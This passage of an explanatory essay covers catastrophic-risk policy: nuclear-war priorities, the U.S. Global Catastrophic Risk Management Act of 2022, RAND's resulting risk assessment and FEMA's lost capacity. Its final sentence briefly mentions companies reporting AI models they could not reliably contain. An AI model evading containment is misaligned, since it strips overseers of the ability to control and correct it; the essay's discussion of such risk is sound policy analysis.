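Someone who distrusts arms control, or who thinks deterrence has kept the peace, may also resist the comparison for reasons unrelated to AI. With that person, it would be better to leave nuclear weapons out and describe what an AI system has done. The forum post *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* suggests a similarly direct approach, telling people that a danger could soon kill them and everyone they know.

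The priority a campaigner gives nuclear war also depends on their aim. Ord estimates about a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century, but only about a 0.1% chance of one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Shulman and Thornley therefore expect someone who cares mainly about the distant future to give nuclear war a lower priority than a government protecting its own citizens would. They list a few measures that serve both aims, including a promise to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

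### A law about every catastrophe

Congress tried the general approach in 2022. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), as introduced by two senators, would have had the president set up a committee of government agencies. The version that passed that December, as part of the annual defence bill, gave the work to the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

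The law, now part of the U.S. Code, defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It required a report within a year and another every ten years. Each must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. The law also required the department to supplement each of the government's main emergency plans with a strategy for feeding and protecting civilians after a catastrophe.

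The department commissioned the first report from RAND, a research institute. It was published around the end of October 2024, about ten months after the deadline, according to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024). The report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), examined AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It concluded that the overall risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade, mainly because of human activity.

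The assessment does not focus on probabilities, although Congress had asked for them. For nuclear war this century, it reports published estimates ranging from "negligible" to more than 80%. It describes the likelihood of an AI catastrophe as deeply uncertain. One of its most exact figures is for a supervolcanic eruption, which happens about once in 15,000 years and which nobody knows a credible way to prevent. Inventing precise numbers would have been wrong, but a range as wide as the one for nuclear war gives an official little help in deciding how much to spend.

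Their recommendations were sensible and general. They wanted more federal research, more international discussion, and plans for the risks that scientists understand well enough. They listed a pause in AI development until safety rules exist as one option. But the 2022 Act gave no agency the money or authority to carry out such measures, whereas Nunn and Lugar had given the Pentagon both, along with a specific job. The Act mainly supplied information, which helps when leaders doubt the danger, but Congress had already recognised the danger by passing it.

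FEMA, which shares responsibility for the law, has since lost much of its capacity. On the fourth day of his second term, President Trump called for FEMA's dissolution in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). The GAO, Congress's auditor, found that FEMA lost more than 4,300 employees in the 2025 fiscal year, 55% more than the year before, and withdrew its strategic plan without replacing it. The strategies for protecting civilians do not appear to be public. RAND's researchers finished their chapter on AI before the Hugging Face attack and before any company reported models it could not reliably contain. The law does not require another assessment until December 2033.
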